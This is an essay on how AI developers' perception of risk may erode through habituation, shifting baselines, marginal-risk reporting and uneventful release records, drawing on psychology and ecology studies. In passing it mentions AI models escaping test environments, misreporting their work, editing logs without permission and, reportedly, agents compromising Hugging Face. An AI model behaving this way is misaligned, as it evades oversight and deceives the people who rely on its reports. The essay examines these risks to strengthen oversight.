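The researchers report that an extensive literature review found only one earlier study that directly related emotional habituation to decisions, and that study concerned dishonesty.

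### Alarms on a virtual road

Construction workers hear reversing alarms all day, and almost none is followed by a collision. *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment* (Kim, Anderson and Ahn, 2021) cites accident reports in which slow-moving vehicles struck workers who had not heeded the warning sounds. This loss of attention to frequent warnings is often called warning fatigue.

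Kim and colleagues reproduced it with 32 students of construction and engineering, half of whom had worked on a building site. Each student swept debris from a virtual road with a real broomstick. A sweeping machine repeatedly approached from behind with its alarm on, stopped at a set distance and reversed. Trucks passed in the next lane. Students had instructions to watch for the machines, and sessions lasted up to about 20 minutes.

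An eye tracker recorded when students looked back at the machine. As the session went on, they let it come closer before checking on it. On a scale from 0 (a student's own shortest checking distance) to 1 (their longest), the distance fell by 0.023 per minute, or almost half the range over a full session.

If students ignored the machine more than 11 times, the simulation made it drive into them unless they got out of the way. A truck could also hit them after about 15 minutes. In total, 24 of the 32 students had a simulated accident, with sound, vibration and dramatised images.

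| Group | Students | Share of approaches checked | Share a week later | Had an accident a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident in the first session | 24 | 38% | 70% | 10 |
| No accident in the first session | 8 | 71% | 78% | 6 |

The large rise from 38 to 70 percent is the best evidence here that a simulated accident can restore vigilance for at least a week. But the students were not randomly assigned to have an accident. Most accidents happened to students who had been unusually inattentive, and people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, with or without an accident. Students who had been hit also knew that the simulation contained a trap, so they may have looked back more often because they expected it again, which would not make them more careful on a real road.

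Students who had been through an accident also shortened their checking distance more slowly in the later session, but the evidence is weak. Kim and colleagues report the p-value as below 0.001 in one place and 0.048 in another. They also treat hundreds of glances by the same few students as independent, which makes chance results look more convincing than they are.

In interviews, most of the students who had been hit said they had concentrated on sweeping and had thought the vehicles were moving normally and posed no threat. So besides becoming habituated, they were absorbed in their task and had concluded from a series of harmless approaches that the vehicles were safe. That conclusion was reasonable until the machine changed its behaviour. Unlike the people on the plank, these students grew less watchful towards something that could hit them within the simulation.

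Varying a warning might slow habituation to it, because habituation is partly specific to the stimulus. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes rats that could switch on a light at the front of their chamber and gradually lost interest in doing so. When the same action switched on a light at the rear instead, they became more active. The light was a reward, not a threat, so this is only indirect evidence about warnings.

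Habituation to a warning may depend more on what follows it than on how it looks. Hall and Rodríguez describe an experiment by Lovibond (1969) in which people's skin response to a light declined when a tone always followed it and when a tone never did. The response declined much less when the tone followed on a random half of the trials. People seem to keep attending to a signal as long as they cannot predict what will follow it.

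AI developers who review alerts from an automated monitor are in a similar position to the sweepers. If 199 of every 200 alerts are harmless, a new colour scheme might hold a reviewer's attention for a while, but a monitor with fewer false alarms would give the reviewer a reason to keep looking.

### Repetition that increases fear

Some repeated threats become more frightening. *Repeated elicitation of the acoustic startle reflex leads to sensitisation* (Götz and Janik, 2011) describes an experiment in which researchers played loud underwater pulses to seven captive grey seals while they took fish from a feeder. Five of the seals flinched, and all five became more fearful from session to session. The odds that a pulse would make them flee more than doubled with each further session. They began leaping out of the pool, and in later sessions they spent more time on land even when the researchers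 played no sound, although they still fetched their fish at those times. They eventually also fled from a quieter sound that always came two seconds before the pulse.

The two seals that never flinched, possibly because their hearing was impaired, habituated and went on feeding.

To find out whether the flinch itself made the difference, Götz and Janik tested two new seals with sounds of the same peak level. The seals got used to the sound when it took 100 milliseconds to reach its peak, but startled and became increasingly fearful when it took 5 milliseconds. The size of these effects is uncertain with so few animals, but the same seals showed both responses.

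This result agrees with Davis and Wagner's in that a gentler rise produced less fear. It also shows how much the findings depend on whether the subject can leave. In most startle experiments the animal cannot leave, and researchers record only its flinch. The seals could get out of the water, and their sensitisation was most visible when they did.

Employees of AI companies can also leave. If those who become more alarmed with each incident resign, sensitisation could be common among developers but rare among the staff still making decisions.

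### What could habituate in an AI developer

Strictly speaking, no developer can have habituated to an AI catastrophe, because none has experienced one, whereas a person can hear a loud tone or work near a reversing machine a hundred times. But developers do repeatedly see possible signs of a catastrophe, such as a model that breaks out of a test environment, misreports its work, or does something its predecessor could not. Habituation could weaken their reactions to these signs, and should do so fastest when the signs are mild and frequent.

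Much of their worry, though, comes from reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. Suppose Marta puts the chance of a major disaster at 10 percent because she thinks nobody knows how to check the goals of a system more capable than its testers. Hearing that argument for the fiftieth time won't frighten her as it did the first time, but repetition gives her no reason to think it less sound. She could feel less alarmed and keep her estimate at 10 percent, as she did in the original example. She could also lower it, if she took her calm as a sign that things must be fine. The experiments on tones, planks and road works don't show which is more likely, because none of them asked people for a probability.

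The evidence applies best to routine vigilance, such as an engineer skimming the logs of a model's test runs for signs of trouble. Much like a student who glances back at a sweeping machine, the engineer has a main task that competes for attention and goes through long stretches in which nothing happens. The evidence is least applicable to a judgement made with colleagues over several weeks, such as whether a company should train a more powerful model.

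Findings about gradual increases are harder to apply to AI, because AI capability has no scale like decibels and does not always grow smoothly, as the large jump to Claude Mythos Preview showed. A company could still adapt Davis and Wagner's experiment. It could show recordings of real incidents to new employees, half of them in order of rising severity and half in random order, and then show everyone the same very serious incident. If the employees who saw the incidents in rising order were less alarmed by the last one and less inclined to report it, the gradual rise in severity would have dulled their reactions, since both groups would have seen the same incidents.

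Dishabituation offers a way to tell habituation from warranted learning in people who are already calm. If Marta stopped worrying about escapes because she had learned that they do no damage, a shock unrelated to AI, such as a burglary at the office, should not change how she reacts to the next escape. If she had merely habituated, the burglary might revive her alarm at escapes for a time. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may have revived alarm in this way, but it also gave developers new evidence of what an escape can lead to, so any renewed worry could simply have been a sensible response.

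This research most directly suggests simulated accidents as a remedy. An AI company could plant a realistic but fake escape in the logs that engineers review, and immediately tell those who missed it. Kim and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that engineers would then check more carefully for at least a week. The researchers also cite a 2004 study in which people who had experienced a simulated equipment failure made safer decisions in equipment tasks than people who had not.

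Drills would probably lose their effect with repetition, as the last of Thompson and Spencer's properties of habituation implies, so the company would have to keep them rare and vary them. It would also have to follow up quickly on each drill. An engineer who has seen several fake escapes may mistake a real one for a drill and wait for someone to announce that it was a drill.

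## Shifting baselines in judging new models

Habituation weakens a person's reaction to something that keeps happening. A reaction can also weaken because the person's standard of comparison has changed. Suppose two engineers test a model that can break into a moderately well-defended network. One last worked with models that could barely write a working script. The other spent last month with a snapshot that broke into the same network a little more slowly. Both are fully alert, but the second has much less reason to be surprised. Her standard is a shifting baseline because it rises with the capabilities she uses it to judge.

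### Fish, birds and forgetting

The idea became well known through fisheries science. Pauly (1995), in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal. If a stock falls by 30 percent during each of three careers, every generation correctly reports a loss of 30 percent, but about two thirds of the fish have gone. Pauly thought old anecdotes, such as a fisherman's complaint about the bluefin tuna that tangled his mackerel nets in the 1920s, could help correct the error.

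In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), Papworth, Rist and colleagues distinguished two forms of the problem: generational amnesia, in which newcomers never knew the earlier state, and personal amnesia, in which people who lived through a change forget that it happened. They also insisted that researchers first establish that the environment changed, because if it didn't, someone who remembers no change is right.

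For *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young fishers did, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. They had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Part of this gap reflects longer experience rather than perception, because someone who has fished for 50 years has seen more losses. The better evidence for a shifted baseline is that few young fishers realised large fish had ever been common, although people who remembered them were still alive.

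Losing a baseline may also affect what people want done about a decline. Jones, Turvey and colleagues studied public perceptions of birds in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020). According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), older participants were more likely to know how far house sparrows and tree pipits had declined, and more likely to support conserving them. The pattern did not hold for the cuckoo. Older people may also favour conservation for other reasons.

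Professionals may be less vulnerable to shifting baselines. Among people who work in conservation management, experience did not significantly affect how abundant they thought species were or had been at their peak, and any effect was probably too small to matter in practice. Conservation managers can consult past counts, much as AI developers can look up old test results.

### Weather that stops being news

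Baselines that shift over a working lifetime are far too slow to explain how someone could get used to a new AI model within months. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found a baseline that shifts faster. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county and week. They then compared each week's temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same place and time of year. Because some counties had warmed or cooled much more than others since the 1980s, they could test whether recent experience of an unusual temperature made people less likely to comment on it.

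People tweeted more about cold weeks when they were colder than the old average, and more about hot, humid weeks when they were hotter than it. But once a county had been 3 °C colder than the old average for more than five years in a row, people there no longer tweeted more about the cold. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, though the estimates for heat are less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier.

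People might have stopped commenting because the cold or heat no longer bothered them. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the emotional tone of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of continuous exposure. Kerlin's *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather* quotes Moore's summary: "extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it." The tone of a tweet is a crude measure of mood, so the study may have missed some adaptation.

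Marta's alarm at escapes faded between January and July, whereas the Twitter users apparently remained uncomfortable but stopped commenting. An engineer could likewise still dislike every escape from a test environment but stop mentioning it in meetings because everyone has heard it before. Her silence would be poor evidence that she had grown calm, but it could still affect the company's decisions.

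Moore and colleagues also applied their moving baseline to climate projections for a high-emissions future. Warming over this century is very large relative to a fixed 1981–2010 baseline, but stays only slightly above zero relative to the moving one. About a quarter of years are cooler than people would expect under the moving baseline.

The timescale does not carry over easily to AI. In December 2026, an AI developer with a baseline of two to eight years would compare a new model with those of 2018 to 2024 and find it astonishing. For shifting baselines to explain eroding risk perception among AI developers, the baselines must move within months. This is possible because people experience the last week of March only once a year, while an engineer may test a new snapshot every few days.

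Some extremes also remain noticeable. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* (Hyde and Albarracín, 2023) matched American survey answers to local heat records. Each record-breaking day in a county in 2022 made residents more likely to think excessive heat was getting worse, even after the researchers accounted for average temperatures and the number of extremely hot days. Sixteen such days predicted a difference in opinion about as large as the one between the average Democrat and a political independent. Nobody can feel that a day has broken a record, so people presumably learned of it from the news or from each other. A report that a model is the first to do something might similarly draw attention back to the longer history, but such reports may have less effect if every release comes with several.

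### A simple model of surprise

A little algebra shows when a moving baseline would hide progress and when it would not. Let x(t) be the capability of the model that arrives at step t, and b(t−1) the baseline an engineer has formed from earlier models. Her surprise is the gap between them:

s(t) = x(t) − b(t−1)

After meeting the model, she moves her baseline some fraction α of the way towards it:

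b(t) = b(t−1) + α · s(t)

If α is 0, her baseline never moves. If α is 1, every model immediately becomes her new normal. When capability rises by a fixed amount g at each step, the next surprise consists of what remains of the old gap plus the new growth:

s(t+1) = (1 − α) · s(t) + g

Surprise stops changing when s = (1 − α) · s + g, which gives s = g/α. With g = 10 and α = 0.5, it settles at 20:

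| Step | Capability | Baseline beforehand | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 120 | 105 | 15 |
| 3 | 130 | 112.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 140 | 121.25 | 18.75 |
| Much later | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |

The model at 1,000 is hardly more surprising than the one at 140. If danger depends on a model's capability but the engineer judges it by her surprise, her perception of risk will stay flat while the danger grows.

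A slowdown would mislead her more. If growth drops from 10 to 5 per step, her surprise falls from 20 to 15, then to 12.5, and eventually to 10. She grows calmer while working with the most capable models she has ever seen.

Accelerating progress is harder to miss. If capability grows by a fraction r at each step, surprise settles at a constant share of capability, r/(r + α), so surprise keeps growing as capability does. With r = 0.1 and α = 0.5, that share is one sixth, so surprise is about 17 when capability is 100 and about 167 when it is 1,000. On these assumptions, a moving baseline delays alarm about exponential progress but does not prevent it.

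But the answer depends on the units in which people experience capability. Suppose each new model can handle tasks twice as long as its predecessor. If the engineer thinks in hours, the step from 8 hours to 16 is eight times as large as the step from 1 to 2, and her surprise grows. If she thinks in doublings, both steps are the same size, as they would be on the decibel scale. Exponential growth is then steady growth with g equal to one doubling, and her surprise settles at two doublings. Which scale people use for AI is an open question, and they may well use different scales for different abilities.

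How often staff see new versions can also affect how surprised they are. Suppose a researcher sees the same growth of 10 as ten snapshots that each improve by 1. If her baseline moves halfway towards each snapshot, her surprise settles at 2, compared with 20 for a colleague who sees only finished models. If her baseline moves halfway only over the whole period, however many snapshots she sees, her surprise at each one settles at about 15. Testing every snapshot should therefore reduce surprise a lot if baselines depend on the number of exposures, but only a little if they depend on time. A company could find out which is the case by asking staff who test every snapshot and staff who see only finished models, before each release, what they expect the model to be able to do.

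How much an ability surprises someone can differ from how dangerous they think it is. An engineer may expect a model to break into a network and still consider that dangerous, or be amazed by a harmless poem. The shifting-baseline explanation therefore applies best to people who haven't thought carefully about how dangerous particular abilities are and judge them by how surprising they seem.

### When borderline cases stop counting

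Baselines can also shift in how people apply a word. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For half of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 percent to 6 percent. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, even when the researchers warned them of the change, told them to be consistent, and offered a $10 bonus to the most consistent participants. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

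With AI, the worry is the reverse, that warning signs become common. Levari and colleagues tested an increase in frequency in only one experiment, with usable data from 22 students. When the share of blue dots shown to one group rose from 6 percent to 50 percent, that group became less likely to call ambiguous dots blue. The experiments on faces and research proposals tested only a decrease, so the idea that people stop recognising threats as they become more common is an extrapolation from coloured dots.

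The shrinkage would affect borderline cases most. Suppose Marta finds that a model edited a log file without permission. She might file this as a serious incident in a year when almost all the oddities she sees are trivial, but as a quirk in a year with escapes every month. She would still call the escapes serious, so her count of serious incidents would rise, but by less than it should.

This effect may not require gradual change. In another experiment, Levari and colleagues cut the share of blue dots from 50 percent to 6 percent at once for some participants and gradually for others. The two groups did not differ significantly, although with 37 participants in three groups the experiment could have missed a modest difference. If a sudden rise works the same way, a large jump in capability could shift what developers count as "serious" about as much as a series of small ones. The boiling-frog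 analogy would then not fit this kind of shift, because it depends on the change being gradual.

Later work has found limits to the effect. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes studies in which the effect appeared when people judged women's body size but not men's. It also discusses a possible explanation, range–frequency theory, in which people judge an item partly by where it lies between the mildest and most extreme examples they have seen, and partly by how it ranks among them. When blue dots become rare, an ambiguous dot ranks higher in blueness among the dots shown, so it looks bluer. Levari found in 2022 that adding more extreme examples of the rarer category reduced or removed the effect, which makes sense if the wider range makes the ambiguous item seem less extreme.

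For AI incidents, the theory implies that the two influences would add up, making Marta even less inclined to call the log-file case serious than frequency alone would. The case ranks lower as incidents become more common, and it also lies further from the top of the range as the worst incidents become more severe.

Feedback could reverse the shift. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people tell cancerous cells from normal ones, notes that people more often show the opposite pattern, reporting a target more readily when it is common. Which pattern appears can depend on whether people are told after each judgement if it was right. An engineer who soon hears whether a suspicious change to the code did any harm might flag such changes more readily as they become common. But when a model shows signs of deception or loss of control, she may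 never find out whether the behaviour would have led to disaster, so the dots are a closer comparison.

### New hires and veterans

Pauly's argument applies most directly to people who join an AI company when its models are already strong. An employee hired in the autumn of 2026 may never have worked there with a model that could not find software vulnerabilities by itself. She could see the next model's hacking ability as a modest improvement, while a colleague hired in 2022 sees it as the latest step in an enormous change.

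The comparison with fisheries is loose, however. Many new hires used public models for years before they joined, so their baseline predates their first day at work. Old models are also much easier to re-examine than past fish stocks, because a developer that has kept an old model can run it beside the new one.

Veterans should be calmer than newcomers about the same model if habituation is the stronger effect, because they have had the longest exposure, but more worried if generational amnesia is stronger, because they have the oldest baselines. A survey could ask both groups to describe what a 2023 model could do, check their answers against test results from that year, and then ask how dangerous the current model is. If newcomers underestimated how much had changed, and those who underestimated it most were the least worried, shifted baselines would be a plausible cause. The survey would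 still have to account for differences between the groups in their jobs and reasons for joining.

Personal amnesia is harder to study, because people can't report an earlier judgement they have forgotten. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* quotes one of the researchers behind the Papworth study warning that memories of past conditions "can be warped by time". An engineer who remembers being just as relaxed in 2024 may be wrong, so her written predictions from that time would be better evidence.

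### Marginal risk

Official risk judgements can also have moving baselines, even when the people who write them remember the past perfectly. This can happen when they assess marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to what existing models and tools already pose. For example, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides cyberattacks into seven steps and examines what frontier AI adds to traditional methods at each one.

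A new model's marginal risk depends on which existing tools it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023 without modern AI systems, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they mean. In the surprise model, a pre-AI baseline corresponds to α = 0 because it never moves. A post-AI baseline corresponds to α = 1 if each new model is the riskiest yet, because every release becomes the baseline for the next.

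Suppose the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack was 2 percent with the technology of 2023, and each of ten successive models adds half a percentage point. A company allows any release whose marginal risk is at most one point. Measured against its predecessor, every model passes, and the yearly chance reaches 7 percent. Measured against 2023, the third model already fails, because it brings the total increase to 1.5 points. The company's arithmetic is correct in both cases. If R₀ is the original risk and R₁ to R₁₀ are the risks after each release, then

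(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₀ − R₉) = R₁₀ − R₀

so a limit on each difference does not limit their sum, unless it also limits the number of releases.

Developers compare their models with both predecessors and rivals. Anthropic found that the cyber abilities of its 5.1 models met or exceeded those of Mythos 5, but this comparison with a predecessor shows little about how far Mythos 5 had already moved from the models of 2023. The best-known example involving rivals is a clause from April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

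The clause commits OpenAI to confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to "still keep safeguards at a level more protective". These are real constraints, and the public acknowledgement in particular would make a silent drift harder, but they do not set a minimum level of safeguards. If a rival's safeguards drop from 10 to 5 on some scale, OpenAI could go down to 6. If the rival later drops to 3, OpenAI could go down to 4. Each adjustment could meet every condition if OpenAI assesses the added risk relative to the situation at the time.

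Marginal risk has a good case as a decision rule, because a company deciding whether to release a model should care about what the release would change. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one prevents few attacks and deprives defenders of a useful tool. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) accordingly describes safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model does more than match the effectiveness of existing tools. Without some such comparison, a company might have to treat a model as dangerous for repeating information available in any library. Anthropic could use this reasoning to defend letting Fable 5.1 search for some software vulnerabilities, since Opus 5 already allowed it.

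If the benefits of each release really outweigh the risk it adds, then ten such releases also have more total benefit than total risk, so pointing out that small increments add up does not refute this argument on its own. The argument fails when a company treats each small increment as zero. An increase of half a percentage point in the chance of a disaster is far too small for most tests to detect, so a company could report no significant added risk ten times while the total risk more than triples, as in the cyberattack example. The argument also fails if some level of total risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits.

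Each developer may also count its rivals' models as part of the background risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 percent if neither of two companies releases a model, and 5 percent if either or both do. Each company, expecting the other to release, correctly calculates that its own release adds no risk. Both release, and together they raise the risk by four percentage points. *Marginal risk is BS* calls the marginal-risk approach "anti-cooperative" because developers should instead coordinate not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks. It also points out that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one company's share of the risk should be three to ten times smaller than the total. That estimate assumes that the risk divides roughly evenly. It does not in the two-company example, where a marginal risk of zero does not show that a company's conduct is harmless.

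Matching a rival's weaker safeguards can also raise total risk directly. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of AI company policies, gives the example of accidents such as harmful health advice, which probably increase with the number of users. If one company's chatbot gives such advice and a second company relaxes its own rules in response, the second company's users are now exposed too. According to the analysis, standards could erode suddenly, if one company lowers its safeguards and many others follow, or gradually, through a "boiling frog" effect of small increases in risk.

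None of this requires anyone's risk perception to have eroded. A company's staff could believe that the total risk is alarming and still report, accurately, that their model adds little to it. But risk perception could erode if readers, including the company's own staff, take "little added risk" to mean "little risk", which is more likely when no document states the total. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safety frameworks typically do not use explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. The Frontier Model Forum describes an alternative to marginal assessment, in which developers hold models to a static standard from a particular point in time. A developer could also report how every model compares with both its predecessor and the technology of 2023. If staff rated the same model as much more dangerous after reading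 the second comparison, the choice of baseline would have been affecting their judgement.

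## What a run of uneventful releases can show

People can grow calmer through habituation and shifting baselines without drawing any conclusions, but they can also grow calmer by reasoning. An engineer may notice that her company has released many models without a disaster and infer that releases are less dangerous than she feared. The students who swept the virtual road reasoned this way about the vehicles behind them. The uneventful releases are some evidence for the engineer's conclusion, and basic probability theory shows how much.

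### Twenty quiet releases

Suppose a company has released 20 models without a disaster. Assume for now that every release carries the same unknown chance of disaster, p, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance of no disasters in 20 releases is then (1 − p)²⁰.

If p is the risk of an incident per release, the chance of 20 uneventful releases in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. Statisticians often treat a result as implausible if its probability is below 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.14, so at the 95 percent confidence level the record rules out only rates above about 14 percent per release. A company that ran a 10 percent risk with every release would still have a 12 percent chance of getting through all 20 without an incident.

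Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a bound. It assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally plausible at the outset. After s disasters in n releases, the chance of disaster at the next release is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. But the rule also gives a chance of 1/2 for the company's first release, which hardly anyone would have believed. Someone who started out less worried than that should end up below 1/22.

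Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of disaster at each release is either 0.1 percent or 5 percent, and considers the two rates equally likely. Twenty releases without a disaster have a 98 percent chance of happening at the lower rate and a 36 percent chance at the higher one, so that record is about 2.7 times as likely at the lower rate. After seeing it, her confidence in the higher rate should drop from 50 to 27 percent, and the chance she gives to a disaster at the next release should drop from about 2.6 to 1.4 percent.

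So she is right to be calmer, but only by a factor of about two. If she now thinks of the next release as practically safe, she has treated weak evidence as conclusive. It would take 60 quiet releases to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

### Models that differ

Even this modest reassurance depends on the next model resembling the last 20. Suppose that models can cause a catastrophe only above a level of capability that no company's models have reached. One engineer thinks models above that level will be safe, while her colleague thinks each will have a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. Both were certain that the first 20 releases would be uneventful, so those releases give neither of them a reason to change their mind. Even 200 releases below that level would not give them one.

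A danger that grows quickly is almost as hard to detect from the record. If the chance of disaster doubles with each release and is 5 percent for the next one, it was 2.5 percent for the last, 1.25 percent for the one before, and so on. All 20 past releases then had a 95 percent chance of passing without a disaster. That record would be only about 1.05 times as likely if there were no danger.

A run of uneventful releases can even be a reason to worry more. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down the river will tell you so. When you pass that point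 and see no sign, you know there is a waterfall, and your chance of dying rises to 10 percent although nothing has gone wrong. An AI developer who fears only much more capable models is in a similar position, because each successful release makes it more likely that such models will arrive.

The record also depends on the safeguards in force at the time. If a company loosens them because nothing has happened, it can no longer rely on the record from the stricter ones. The releases are also not fully independent, since the same people and monitoring tools may have checked them all. A flaw in a shared tool could leave every model exposed to one kind of failure that hasn't come up yet.

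### Rare events learned from experience

People may take more reassurance from an uneventful record than these calculations justify. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between two options with different payoffs. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before choosing one to play for real money. Each student worked on three of six such problems.

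In the problem most like a rare disaster, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Thirty-six percent of the students who read the odds chose the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who learned by sampling. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if the samplers underweighted rare events.

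The main reason is that the samplers often hadn't seen the rare event. They pressed the two buttons a median of only 15 times in total per problem, and 78 percent saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, as did 6 of the other 13. Small samples tend to mislead in this direction because they are more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. In 20 draws, an event with a 10 percent chance occurs twice on average. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that, of 1,000 people making 20 draws each, 392 would see the event once or never, and 323 would see it three times or more.

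Recent draws also had more influence than early ones. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75 percent of final choices, and the first half only 59 percent. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws a person sees.

But if a student's samples happened not to include the 32-point loss, choosing the gamble was reasonable. Fox and Hadar raised this objection in 2006. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe it and argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error explains.

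Unlike the samplers, AI developers also know what they are supposed to fear, so experiments that combined description with experience are a closer match. In one, people chose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, and saw the result each time. At first they tended to prefer the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds they preferred the gamble. Both options lose the same amount on average, so neither preference is a mistake. The switch is harder to defend, because people already knew the odds and a few results could not have taught them more about the risk. Still, they were playing for small sums and expected many more rounds, whereas a developer who fears human extinction could not try again after it happened.

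### Near misses

AI developers' records include some incidents. Models have broken out of test environments, and OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face. Many such events are near misses, meaning they could have caused serious harm but did not.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied how people judge events in which chance helped avert failure. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Some were students, and others were employees and contractors of NASA, which had lost the space shuttle Challenger after warning signs on earlier flights. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager who failed. If only luck separated the near miss from the failure, those two managers deserved similar ratings.

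In another study, Dillon and Tinsley showed all participants the same data on failures, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. The near-miss information led people to choose a riskier option because the risk felt lower, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The researchers suggest that the feeling of risk comes from associations and the estimate from applying rules.

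Marta's alarm also faded while her 10 percent stayed the same, although in this study the participants' decisions followed the feeling. The study is the closest thing to a direct demonstration of eroded risk perception among people with professional experience of dangerous technology. But the participants were judging hypothetical projects, and reading a paragraph about near misses is very different from living through them for several years.

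Harmless escapes should offer little reassurance. Suppose 20 releases produced four escapes, none of which did damage. By the same method as before, the four escapes rule out only a chance of damage above 53 percent per escape. They also show that escapes happen in roughly one release in five, which should worry anyone who thought they were rare.

Near misses can make people more careful if they see them as narrow escapes. According to *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near miss) underestimate the danger and take more risks afterwards. People who see it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss) do more to protect themselves. *Interpreting near misses*, from AIHA, an association for occupational health professionals, describes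 these more as two ways of seeing the same event than as two kinds of event. It adds that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, whose scores predicted how people would respond to a near-miss disaster scenario. A company could have people with opposite tendencies review the same incident. False alarms do not always breed complacency, either. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes that approached the Carolinas in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina, but the researchers found no evidence that this had a "cry wolf" effect when Fran followed.

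An incident report can make the same event sound reassuring ("the monitor stopped the agent within an hour") or alarming ("the agent had an hour of unsupervised internet access"). Which description is fairer depends on why no harm followed. If the monitor was built to catch such behaviour and did so, the incident is evidence that it works. If the agent happened to finish its task before it found anything valuable, the company was lucky and should not lower its estimate of the danger.

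### The fears about GPT-2

AI companies have been too alarmed before. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but published only a version less than a tenth of its full size. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI released larger versions in stages to allow time to analyse risks and benefits. Medium and large versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. By then several outside researchers had replicated the work in whole or in part, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

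In November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though a partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. Survey respondents gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI cited the small increase since August as a reason to release the full model. The increase since May was more than four times as large, so even this early decision depended on a baseline that had moved with each release.

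Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director during the episode and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on it in 2024 in *Import AI 375*. He writes that every misuse on the list did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and so far with less serious effects than he had expected. OpenAI also missed what he considers probably the most disruptive use, producing low-grade content for money. He concludes that people like him have a poor record of predicting when harms will arrive and how severe they will be, and that OpenAI had not run enough experiments to support each of its fears. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* likewise found, after two years of offering GPT-3 and other models to developers, that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most.

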